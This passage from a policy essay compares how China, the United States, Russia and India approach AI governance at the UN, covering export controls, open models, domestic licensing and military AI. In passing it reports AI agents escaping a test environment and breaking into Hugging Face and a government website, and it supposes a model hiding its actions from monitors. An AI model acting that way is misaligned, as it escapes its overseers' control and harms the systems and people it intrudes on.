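Zhang wanted each country to remain free to build a system of governance suited to its own national conditions, so making the UN the "main channel" does not imply an inspectorate. The UN would agree on norms and perhaps technical standards, and each government would apply them at home. Chinese speakers also nearly always say that a global framework must rest on broad consensus, which would give any determined objector, including China, great influence over its content. Norway and Finland want an institution that can enable verification. The Chinese formula is compatible with such an institution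 but does not commit China to supporting one.

### Technology blocs and export controls

China's other constant theme is opposition to American restrictions on technology. Officials in the Biden administration described their policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a limited set of sensitive technologies, such as the most advanced chips. Chinese diplomats began using the phrase to criticize the policy. In 2023 Zhang accused "a certain developed country" of building exclusive clubs to preserve its dominance. The South China Morning Post's *China hits out at 'a certain country'* focused on that accusation.

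Fu went further at the Council's briefing on science in October 2024. He said the real purpose of these barriers was to entrench a monopoly, and that such man-made divisions would harm international peace and security more than the risks of the technology itself, according to KBC's *Chinese envoy urges balance between tech development and security*. If China still holds this view, it considers export controls a more urgent problem than an AI system that escapes its operators. Guo's remarks two years later suggest that China has since become more concerned about loss of control, but Beijing has not withdrawn Fu's statement.

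In September 2026 Fu presented the complaint as a safety issue. He told the Council that each country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its needs and the market. He said that exclusive circles that force states to take sides lead to separate technical standards and incompatible systems, which he considered a serious hidden danger for global security. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026) reports that he attributed this behaviour to some large powers' desire to monopolise their advantage and seek "digital hegemony". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay there, according to CNews's *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026).

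Part of this argument is sound. If two groups of countries test models and define incidents differently, a warning from one may mean little to the other, which would make a fast-moving accident harder to handle. But it does not follow that AI becomes easier to control when more developers can buy the best chips. Each additional developer at the frontier is another place from which a system could escape, unless all of them accept the same tests. China speaks of access and safety as if they always go together, but they may not when the access is to advanced chips.

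Trade is also at stake. At the Council in 2025, Kratsios, of the White House, advertised an American programme for exporting complete packages of AI technology. Chinese models have gained users around the world, partly because they can cost less, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Fu defends every country's right to choose its supplier, and Chinese companies stand to benefit from that right.

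### Open-source models

China wants more developers to release their models openly, so that others can download, run and modify them. Fu asked for this in the Council in September 2026, and had promoted it to developing countries that May in Fu (2026), *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*. Open models appeal to countries that cannot afford to train a large model or do not want to depend on a foreign company's servers.

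Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, made the safety case for open models at the Paris summit in February 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, she accepted that open models carry risks, but said that openness helps people find and repair security flaws in time. She worried more about the completely opaque models of some large foreign companies. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the stage, feared that criminals would use open models, though he granted that outsiders can find problems in them more easily.

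In this account, neither of them mentioned the problem that open models pose for Zhang's stop button. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off for every user at once. Once it publishes the model, thousands of people may hold copies, and no company or government can recall them all. Users can also remove the safeguards. Open release gives more people control over how they use AI, but makes it harder to stop a dangerous system everywhere. China has argued for both open models and a stop button without explaining how to reconcile them for the most capable systems.

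### Help for developing countries

China's main success in the General Assembly is a July 2024 resolution on capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI. China drafted the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus about three months after an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Several Council members have since mentioned the two together as the foundation of the UN's work on AI. In 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, praised the Chinese resolution as the first multilaterally agreed blueprint for capacity-building.

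Beijing followed it in September 2024 with an action plan whose first principle is sovereign equality, and with a Group of Friends at the UN, which it leads with Zambia. "Capacity-building has long been a cornerstone of global AI governance," Fu told the group in 2025, China Daily (2025) reported. By May 2026 the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, which nearly 200 representatives of member states attended. This is useful but modest, at about one participant per UN member in two years. Ma promised more in September 2025, announcing 200 programmes on the digital economy and AI for developing countries.

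Chinese speakers mostly argue from fairness rather than control. Fu said in December 2024 that AI technology is not "a pie to be divided among a small group" and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people (China Daily, 2024). His address to the Group of Friends in May 2026 covered industrial uses, open-source technology, computing power, data and talent, but did not mention human control or safety. A good argument about control could also be made, because a ministry without engineers cannot check the AI systems it imports, and training those engineers gives its government more control.

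### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at the Shanghai conference where China also released its action plan. Chinese officials said its purposes were to cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization existed by 23 September 2026. Fu told the Council that it had been founded in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and he invited more countries to join what he called an open platform.

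In Xinhua's account of the speech, he named none of its members and mentioned no power to test models, inspect developers or investigate incidents. The declared purposes do not require such powers and suggest that, at least at first, the body would support cooperation and development rather than regulate frontier AI.

The organisation fits awkwardly with China's principles. Beijing wants the UN to be the main channel and condemns exclusive clubs, yet it has promoted a separate body based in a Chinese city. China can reply that a body open to every state is not exclusive, and that the UN's two new bodies cannot run large programmes. How convincing this reply is will depend on who joins and whether members other than China can set the agenda.

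### Rules at home

Chinese diplomats cite domestic regulation as evidence that their country is serious about controlling AI. In December 2024 Fu listed a 2017 national development plan, a 2021 code of ethics and 2023 rules on generative AI, which he called the world's first legislation on the subject. China also regulates algorithms and training data, and requires clear labels on AI-generated content. Trump, by contrast, has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific rules.

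Zhao reports in *China's UN envoy calls for 'forward-looking' AI research and regulation* that Zhang used the United States as a cautionary tale at a meeting of China's top political advisory body, because companies, not the government, control much of the technology there. Fu told the Council in September 2026 that businesses, "especially tech giants", should submit to legal regulation and public oversight, dpa-AFX reported. In Chinese policy, then, human control includes state control over companies. On this point, China's practice at home is closer to its diplomacy than critics might expect.

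The match is weaker for loss of control. The 2023 rules deal largely with content, data and users' rights. They cover generative AI that a company offers to the public in China, but exempt systems that it only develops or uses internally. If agents escaped from a test environment at a Chinese laboratory, as the OpenAI agents did, the accident would begin outside the scope of those rules, although general laws against hacking would still apply.

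China deals with loss of control more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, a guidance document. The first edition, published in September 2024, already described a future in which AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Chinese authorities released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, the day before Guo's remarks. It updates the risk classification and recommends technical safeguards and governance measures, according to ETV Bharat. These recommendations do not oblige a company to stop training a model. The earlier editions show that Chinese experts and officials were writing about AI escaping control well before that summer's incidents, and did not take up the idea only to answer the Americans.

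### Objections and replies

The charge of vagueness is easy to support. A Chinese company might find, during a test, that its new model hides some of its actions from the people monitoring it. In its Council statements, China does not say whether the company would have to stop training or tell other governments, or whether foreign experts could examine the model. The full texts from 2023, 2024 and 2025 contain no offer to let outsiders inspect Chinese systems.

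China can point to some practical proposals in reply. Zhang asked for evaluation throughout a system's life. In December 2024 Fu proposed risk assessment, testing, and different treatment for different categories of risk. In September 2026 he called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also reported. However, none of these proposals sets a threshold at which a developer must act. China could add that one country should not dictate the details of a framework meant to rest on consensus. That is a reason to leave a UN text open, but it does not explain why China gives so few details of the limits it would accept for itself.

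A related suspicion is that China uses the language to compete with Washington. On 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI and claimed that China would benefit from efforts to restrict the technology. His claim has some logic, since a rule that slows everyone hurts the leader most. The way Beijing presents its case abroad adds to the suspicion. Xinhua's Chinese report of the November debate included Fu's demand for human control. Its English version, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), quoted his opposition to technological barriers and "bloc confrontation" but left out that demand, though an editor may have cut it for space.

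Guo answered that "no single country or enterprise" can develop effective solutions on its own. That is true whatever China's motive for saying so, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The constraints China accepts are more telling than its motive. Its domestic rules constrain Chinese companies, but its foreign proposals so far, which call for fewer export controls, less exclusive alliances and more sharing of technology, would mainly constrain the United States. China would answer the objection far better by offering to open its own frontier laboratories to checks by others than by making more speeches.

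At the 2023 meeting, the United States also raised the question of who controls AI, warning against its use to censor or repress people, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*. The 2023 Chinese rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so controlling a chatbot in China partly means keeping it within political limits. Beijing usually responds by appealing to sovereignty, arguing that each state may regulate according to its own conditions. This defends the government's right to set the limits but does not help citizens who disagree with them.

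The last objection concerns China's armed forces, which showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at their parade in Beijing in September 2025. The display shows that China is investing heavily in machines that could one day select and attack targets by themselves, though it does not prove that any of them already does so. In June 2026 Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

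Shen replied that China gives priority to preventing risks, and that responsible military use matters for everyone's security. Fu said that states should act prudently and keep the final decision in human hands. The two positions are consistent, because China has never promised to do without military AI. It opposes lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, which it defines narrowly. A commander who sends a drone to find and destroy tanks within a set area has arguably made the final decision at launch, even if no person sees the target before the drone strikes.

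## The United States: each nation controls AI for itself

China wants governments to write the rules for AI together at the UN. The United States opposed this at the Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026, where Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Washington "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", repeating what Trump had told the General Assembly the day before. Both men objected to other countries having a say in how the United States controls AI, but neither argued that AI should go uncontrolled.

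### The argument in September 2026

"You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council, according to The Indian Express. He wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each government could build its own expertise. A strong version of this argument is that treaties take years to negotiate and are hard to amend. If diplomats agree on a list of dangerous abilities, developers may soon discover that the worst ones are missing, and a national agency could correct the list much faster.

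Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory, so their governments can examine the most capable models only if a foreign company lets them. The UN's Scientific Panel could help them understand the technology, but the United States voted against appointing its members. It was more concerned about the UN's authority than about what other governments might learn from the panel.

Kratsios next appealed to democracy. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said, according to MeriTalk, and he advised other countries to do likewise. Voters can remove a legislator who regulates badly but not an international official, and many governments with a vote at the UN never face a free election. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told the same meeting that the biggest decisions belonged with governments accountable to their people and not with "labs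 in San Francisco alone", but he took this as a reason for international cooperation. Such cooperation is compatible with democratic accountability, because the US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to consent to a treaty, so elected representatives would still decide whether America joined one.

The administration also thinks that a world regulator would slow progress and endanger liberty. Kratsios promised "permissionless innovation", in which companies build and release products without seeking approval first. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he had said that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", as Common Dreams reported. A year before that Council meeting, he had warned the Council that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes tyranny more likely. A body that decided which models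 may exist would have great power over what people can read and write, and governments that censor at home would help run it. The seriousness of the danger depends on the body's remit. An inspectorate that tested only whether a model could help design a virus would have little power over speech.

The administration relies on existing law to deal with actual harm. Trump told the Assembly that the government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, which it had already used "very powerfully" on this subject. He named no case in the long extract that the conservative site RedState's *Trump* (2026) printed. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, so existing law covers much of the misuse people fear. It is less suited to loss of control. The main federal hacking statute applies to somebody who *intentionally* enters a computer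 without authorisation, and it is hard to say who had that intention when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face might sue for damages, but only after the break-in.

Trump was harsher than Kratsios about the warnings. He said they came from "the very same people" who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*. That description doesn't fit the people who warned the Council the next day, two of whom run companies that build AI.

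### Calling AI "superintelligence"

In the same speech, Trump asked the world to stop saying "artificial intelligence" because, he said, the first word makes it "sound fake". His order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires executive branch agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead on their websites and in letters, reports and policy documents. They do not have to alter older regulations or contracts.

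The order renames AI but does not, for now, change what the term covers. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'* quotes the clause that applies the existing legal definition of AI to the new term. That definition covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which includes a spam filter. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to consider, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

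Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people in nearly every field. If a UN delegate using that definition proposed that nobody build superintelligence until scientists know how to control it, the proposal would hold back one kind of future system. Under the American definition, it would also ban spam filters, so an American diplomat could dismiss it as absurd without discussing the future system.

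The confusion over the word "superintelligence" began before Trump signed the order. Two Turkish outlets reported Kratsios's Council speech in almost identical terms but explained the word differently. News' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) described it as Trump's name for artificial intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* said it referred to frontier capabilities. A reader of the second report would think Washington had rejected international control of only the most advanced systems, when it had rejected such control of AI in general.

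Trump's slogan, "whoever wins superintelligence wins", is ambiguous in the same way. It could refer to a race to build a machine that outthinks everybody, which might have a single winner, or to the ordinary business of selling chips, chatbots and software, where it is less obvious why there would be only one.

The White House justified the new name in a fact sheet, saying that it accurately conveys what the technology can do. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* describes the aim as improving public opinion, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Both may be true, but the official reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy, because the case for having somebody check these systems gets stronger as they become more powerful.

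### What changed after 2024

The United States used to seek support on AI at the UN. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. It encouraged states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, to protect human rights throughout a system's life and to help developing countries benefit. The resolution was non-binding, did not cover military uses and created no new body.

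When Blinken chaired the Council that December, he spoke of setting "rules of the road" and said that the United States, as home of the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI developed. According to the United Nations transcript, his main examples were voluntary promises the government had obtained from American companies, such as marking AI-generated content and protecting their models from hackers. The G7, under Japan's leadership, had then expanded these promises into its own voluntary code of conduct.

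At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios (2026) later recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. The Trump administration went further at the Council's debate in September 2025, when Kratsios openly rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. *Kratsios On AI*, from the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, praises the speech as respectful but firm and takes it to mean that the UN would not dictate American policy.

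Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, replied that it was "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into regulation, because regulation stays with sovereign states, as NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. He was right about the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kratsios had more to object to a year later, when more than 20 leaders had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and Bengio wanted licences for frontier AI. This gives some support to Kratsios's fear that dialogue drifts towards governance, although the leaders who signed were responding to what AI systems had done that summer as well as to earlier UN talks.

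Much of US AI policy nevertheless carried over from Biden to Trump. Neither administration proposed a binding treaty on AI, and both preferred commitments by companies. Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, made American leadership its first objective. Both administrations restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Both also defended human judgement in the use of weapons but resisted a treaty on it. Even model testing continued. Biden's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Trump's officials removed "safety" from the institute's name the following year but kept it as the government's contact with the laboratories.

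The two administrations therefore disagree mostly about non-binding texts and bodies. Biden's diplomats thought such texts spread American ideas with little downside. Their successors see them as a first step towards control by others, and have opposed even an advisory panel.

### The biological-weapons proposal

One American proposal of 2025 doesn't fit this pattern. On 23 September, the day before Kratsios rejected centralised control, Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Trump promised to pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role (Trump, 2025, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*).

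The offer was striking because the United States had rejected a draft agreement to add inspections to the Convention in 2001. Trump did not explain how the system would work. Software might compare equipment purchases, scientific papers and satellite images, and flag suspicious-looking laboratories. But the fermenters that make a vaccine can also grow a pathogen, so inspectors would still have to visit, and the government concerned would have to let them in.

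No design or draft agreement is known to have followed. A year later, Kratsios listed American measures for the Council, including testing with the laboratories, centres for sharing information about software weaknesses, and guidance on existing law, according to MeriTalk. The list did not include the verification system. The idea still matters for the argument about sovereignty, because a verification system that everyone can trust must let other countries check its findings, including those about the United States.

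### Control at home

Meanwhile, the US government was taking more control of AI. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He began the order by refusing to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation, then acknowledged that advanced AI creates "new national security considerations" and made it policy to work with companies on protecting computer systems. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly created no licensing requirement.

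On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls can end a model's release even within the United States. American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and a company that offers a model to the public cannot easily screen out every foreigner.

The government restored access in stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let some companies and agencies resume using Mythos, one of the models, having "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*, 2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described these events as amounting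 to a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The administration can answer that verdict by saying that the framework is voluntary, that the block lasted 19 days, and that an elected government was using powers Congress had already given it. These points fit what Kratsios told the Council about using existing tools. But in practice, a developer that declines to share its model now knows that the government can stop the release. This has the main effect of a licence, so "permissionless innovation" describes the policy poorly.

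The arrangement also lacks two things that normally make licensing tolerable: criteria that applicants can read and a way to appeal against a refusal. The administration has refused to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law on judicial review. In *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt wrote that investors had claimed to back Trump to protect AI, and that Trump was now "shutting down AI". In Masnick's view, these investors had really wanted access and power, and a system with undisclosed criteria rewards both.

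This is state control of AI exercised through the developer, but it mainly governs who may use a finished model. OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, so a check before public release may come too late to prevent a similar accident. Testing with the laboratories could help if it starts early enough, but the public cannot tell whether it does.

The appeal to elected legislatures also looks weaker at home. The president and a cabinet department imposed these controls without new legislation. When Republicans in Congress tried in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years, the Senate struck out the ban. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argues that 50 sets of rules would cripple an industry that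 sells nationwide, so the country should have a single set. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, and Britain makes much the same argument for international ones.

### Harm that crosses borders

The strongest objection to the American position is that AI accidents may spread beyond the country that caused them. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* asked how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad designed with AI's help, or from a self-replicating cyberthreat. It also warned that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, because the country in second place would have a strong reason to cripple the leading country's programme.

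Kratsios replies that each country should regulate the AI within its reach. Very few countries have frontier laboratories, so if the United States and China each controlled their own developers and warned each other of trouble, they would address most of the danger at the frontier without a world body. The two governments were discussing a channel for such warnings that September. American officials can add that a government that already supervises a laboratory can act within days, as the Commerce Department did in June, while the Security Council has never adopted a resolution on AI.

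The other 191 UN members would have to take this on trust. As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and reached files that were not public. Australia can pass its own laws, but OpenAI builds and tests its agents in the United States, so even if each nation controlled AI for itself, Australia would have to ask American officials what happened.

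The administration's offer to its allies has a similar difficulty. It promotes American AI exports as a route to independence, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as the pursuit of "real AI sovereignty". Kratsios told the Council, "We want you, our allies and partners, to share in the benefits," as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported. A buyer that runs an American model on its own machines does gain some independence. But a buyer that rents access over the internet would have no vote if the Commerce Department repeated its decision of June 2026, and could lose that access overnight.

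Other critics challenge the idea of a race. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the administration treats American primacy as a matter of national security, it can call any slowing of American AI dangerous. Washington has reason to fear a pause that only one side observes, because it would help the other side. That fear is a weaker argument against limits that both sides can verify, which Amodei asked the Council for.

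The United States also differed in tone from other governments that week. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's language. Isolation does not make a government wrong, and Xi gave up nothing by calling for human control. The United States had forced a company to withdraw its best models, which is more than most of the governments calling for control had done by then. It made that decision alone and offered other countries no part in later ones.

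## Russia and India: human control on terms each state sets

Russia took a position close to Washington's at the same Security Council meeting, though it did not mention globalist schemes. Alexander Repkin, its deputy ambassador to the UN, said on 23 September 2026 that the first priority in reducing AI's risks is to keep its functions under human control, Xinhua reported. He said each state should set those controls at the national level. Any international dialogue, he added, should take place between governments, include all of them and proceed by consensus.

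These conditions matter more than the principle of human control. Under consensus, any participant, including Russia, can block a text. In a dialogue between governments, companies and scientists can be advisers at most. If a state chooses its own form of control, other states can't easily show that it has broken the rule. India, whose ambassador addressed the Council two months later, also distrusts definitions written elsewhere, but it is more willing than Russia to accept some rules.

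### What Russia counts as control

Oleg Postnikov, who heads the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, gave a fuller account in October, speaking about military AI in Interfax's *Олег Постников: не стоит сгущать краски в оценке военного ИИ* (2026). He said that states choose the specific forms of human control themselves and that control does not require a person to operate the system directly.

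There is a practical case for this. Suppose a soldier steers an attack drone by radio and the enemy jams the signal two kilometres short of the target. If the soldier must approve the strike at the last moment, the drone cannot attack. If the soldier only has to set the area, type of target and time limit before launch, the drone can fly on and attack by itself. Postnikov's wording covers both arrangements, but it also covers much weaker ones, since a state could say that it exercised control when it tested the drone at the factory.

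Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council's debate on technology and security at sea that he saw no convincing grounds for "preventive" restrictions on military AI, according to Взгляд's *Небензя: Россия не видит причин для ограничений «военного» ИИ* (2026). He thinks existing law deals with the remaining dangers. He singled out Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon.

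Postnikov wants states to study existing law and agree on terms, starting with "artificial intelligence", before they discuss new rules. The request is fair, given that one government renamed the technology that year. But agreeing on a definition can take a very long time, and states can make rules without one. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, although they have never agreed where outer space begins.

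Interfax also asked about warnings from American companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, that AI could escape control. Postnikov accepted that nobody should ignore the potential risks of military AI, but he called the challenges hypothetical. He advised against being too pessimistic, because such systems are fast and good at analysing large amounts of data. Eleven days later, Nebenzya went further, arguing that technical progress becomes a threat only when it falls into the wrong hands.

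That view does not account for an accident like the one at Hugging Face, where the technology was in the hands of a company testing its own product. It also fits badly with what Russia told the Council in September 2025. Dmitry Polyanskiy, then Nebenzya's deputy, warned that rivals racing to advance a technology "not yet fully known or controllable" might endanger humanity, as an arms race does (TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity*). A technology that nobody can fully control is dangerous no matter who has it. The two men may have differed because Polyanskiy was attacking a race that the United States leads and Nebenzya was defending weapons that Russia makes.

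### Russia's doubts about the Council

Russia has questioned the Council's role since its first meeting on AI. Reuters reported that in July 2023 Polyanskiy asked whether the Council should be discussing AI at all and said the subject needed years of expert discussion, which specialised forums had already begun. By December 2024 Russia was also objecting to Western power over the rules, and the United Nations put its warning against "West-Led Rules" in the headline of its summary of that month's meeting. In 2025 Polyanskiy called AI a new factor that could affect the stability of the whole system of international relations, as quoted in *Russia Sounds Alarm Over AI’s Negative Impact On Global Stability* (2026).

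In September 2026, РАПСИ reported, the Russian mission explained its objection. It argued that a group of Western countries predominates in the Council and so would probably use it to impose a self-interested approach on everyone and strengthen their lead in AI, at the expense of specialised forums open to all.

This is a weak claim about the Council's powers. Western states held at most six seats in 2026, at least three too few to pass a resolution even if Russia had no veto. They also did not agree among themselves about global standards. Latvia's ambassador said that the Council had no intention of creating global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*.

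The objection has more force against Council actions short of a resolution. No permanent member can veto a procedural decision, so nine votes are enough to put a subject on the agenda. Latvia and Greece had also created an Informal Expert Group on emerging threats, which was due to meet for the first time in November. Such a group can influence which dangers the Council hears about and who describes them, though it cannot bind Russia.

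### Russia's alternative in the General Assembly

Russia chose the General Assembly as its forum for civilian AI, and the Second Committee approved its draft on 24 November 2026. The draft supports the work of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and affirms the UN's central role in discussing AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, China and India voted for it. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, asks for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes reported 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

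Here Russia disagreed with the United States, which had voted against appointing the Panel. Russia also went against its own principle by winning a majority vote over Western objections, two months after Repkin had told the Council that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus. Repkin's reported speech did not distinguish between rules, for which a government may sensibly want consensus, and recommendations, for which it may sensibly accept a majority.

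Russia is also inconsistent in how it treats countries that lack the technology. Dmitry Chumakov, another deputy ambassador, presented the vote as a victory for states that want a digital future "without being dictated to by a handful of states and corporations". But Postnikov had told Interfax that most governments seeking an immediate ban on autonomous weapons have no serious work of their own in the field. Russia treats a country's lack of technology as a reason to listen to it on civilian AI but not on military AI, even though countries without autonomous weapons may be the most likely to face them.

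At the APEC summit in Shenzhen that November, Vladimir Putin offered to work with other countries on AI on condition that the work preserved national sovereignty and protected data, according to Life.ru's *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ в комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026).

### India: judgement, oversight and access

India's statement for the Council's September 2025 debate, as published on its UN mission's website, does not mention human control. Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, asked states in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (2025) not to stigmatise technologies or restrict access to them for development. He also said that India supported collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, and cited India's framework for judging whether the AI its forces use is trustworthy. When India launched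 this framework in 2024, it listed reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy as the principles, with no separate heading for human control.

George also used his speech to accuse Pakistan, then a member of the Council, of sponsoring terrorism under the protection of nuclear weapons, though he referred to it only as a neighbour. He said that responsible conduct applies to all of a state's policy. India was telling the Council that it would not be lectured on military restraint by a government it regards as an aggressor.

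In the debate of 24 November 2026, India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, set out four considerations, which Free Press Journal's *'AI Must Not Replace Human Judgement'* reports at length. He said that technology must remain human-centric and serve peace, and that its use in conflict must be responsible, respect sovereignty and follow international law. He also said that states must deal with misuse, particularly by terrorists, and that the new technology must not deepen existing inequalities. None of the four is about an AI system that escapes its operators' control.

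On autonomous weapons, Parvathaneni called for "human judgement and oversight", which is not quite human control. An officer can oversee a system without being able to stop it in time, and can exercise judgement hours earlier, when planning the operation. He also said that the judgement required depends on "the operational context and characteristics of the weapons system". This is sensible, because a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs different rules from a drone above a town. But he did not say who decides what the context allows. In practice, the army using the weapon would decide. He was firmer about blame, which he said must always rest with humans.

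He also did not explain what respect for sovereignty would require. In the same speech he praised satellite imagery and software that could help the UN anticipate crises, so he may partly have meant that nobody should use such tools to watch a country without its consent. ETV Bharat reported that he wanted international cooperation on AI to show "due regard to national priorities and developmental needs", which suggests he also meant that each state should be free to choose its own rules.

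### Why access and weapons belong together for India

Parvathaneni complained of "technology denial" and of export controls that some states use to stay ahead. India has long experience of both. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967, and India has never joined it. When India tested its first device in 1974, supplier countries responded by forming a group to restrict nuclear exports. In 1991 India ordered rocket engines from Moscow, along with the technology to build them, but two years later, under American pressure, Russia agreed to supply only the engines. When the Biden administration limited AI chip exports worldwide in January 2025, it capped India's purchases but not those of America's closest allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

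Because of this history, India sees a weapons treaty and export controls as parts of the same problem. The same cameras, chips and software can help a drone recognise a tank or a farm machine recognise a weed. If a treaty banned some autonomous weapons, suppliers would have a new reason to withhold these components, and India expects that it would be among the countries refused. It can therefore ask for wider access to AI and insist on human judgement while still resisting a treaty, as it did in 2023 when it voted with Russia against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India wants to keep the question in the CCW, which Parvathaneni said balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and where India can block any decision.

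### The case for national control

Russia and India share an argument based on sovereignty, which is most persuasive for everyday civilian AI. If a welfare office in Chennai uses a system that misreads Tamil names and denies people their rations, Indian officials are better placed to notice and correct the error than an inspector in Geneva. Parvathaneni warned of such biases of language and social background. The argument is much weaker for frontier models, because it would leave their safety to the United States and China, even though Russia and India both object to dominance by a few countries.

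They also argue that armies have different needs. Postnikov said that work on military AI must respect the legitimate defence interests of all states. A country whose enemy jams its radios has a stronger reason to want autonomous weapons than one that fights only insurgents. This is a good reason to allow exceptions to a common rule, but it does not show that each army should write its own rules.

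The fear that rules will freeze an existing advantage is the most serious part of the case. Postnikov said that the Western idea of "responsible" military AI, a set of voluntary norms, exists only to secure the lead of a narrow group of countries. Belarus had complained in the Council in 2025 that the West was drawing a "silicon curtain" between itself and everyone else. The worry is reasonable when a rule lets some states keep what it forbids to others, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. It is much less reasonable when a rule binds everyone equally, because a ban on weapons that select human targets without approval would most restrict the armies closest to having good ones. India has accepted equal bans before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also has inspectors, and finished destroying its stockpile in 2009.

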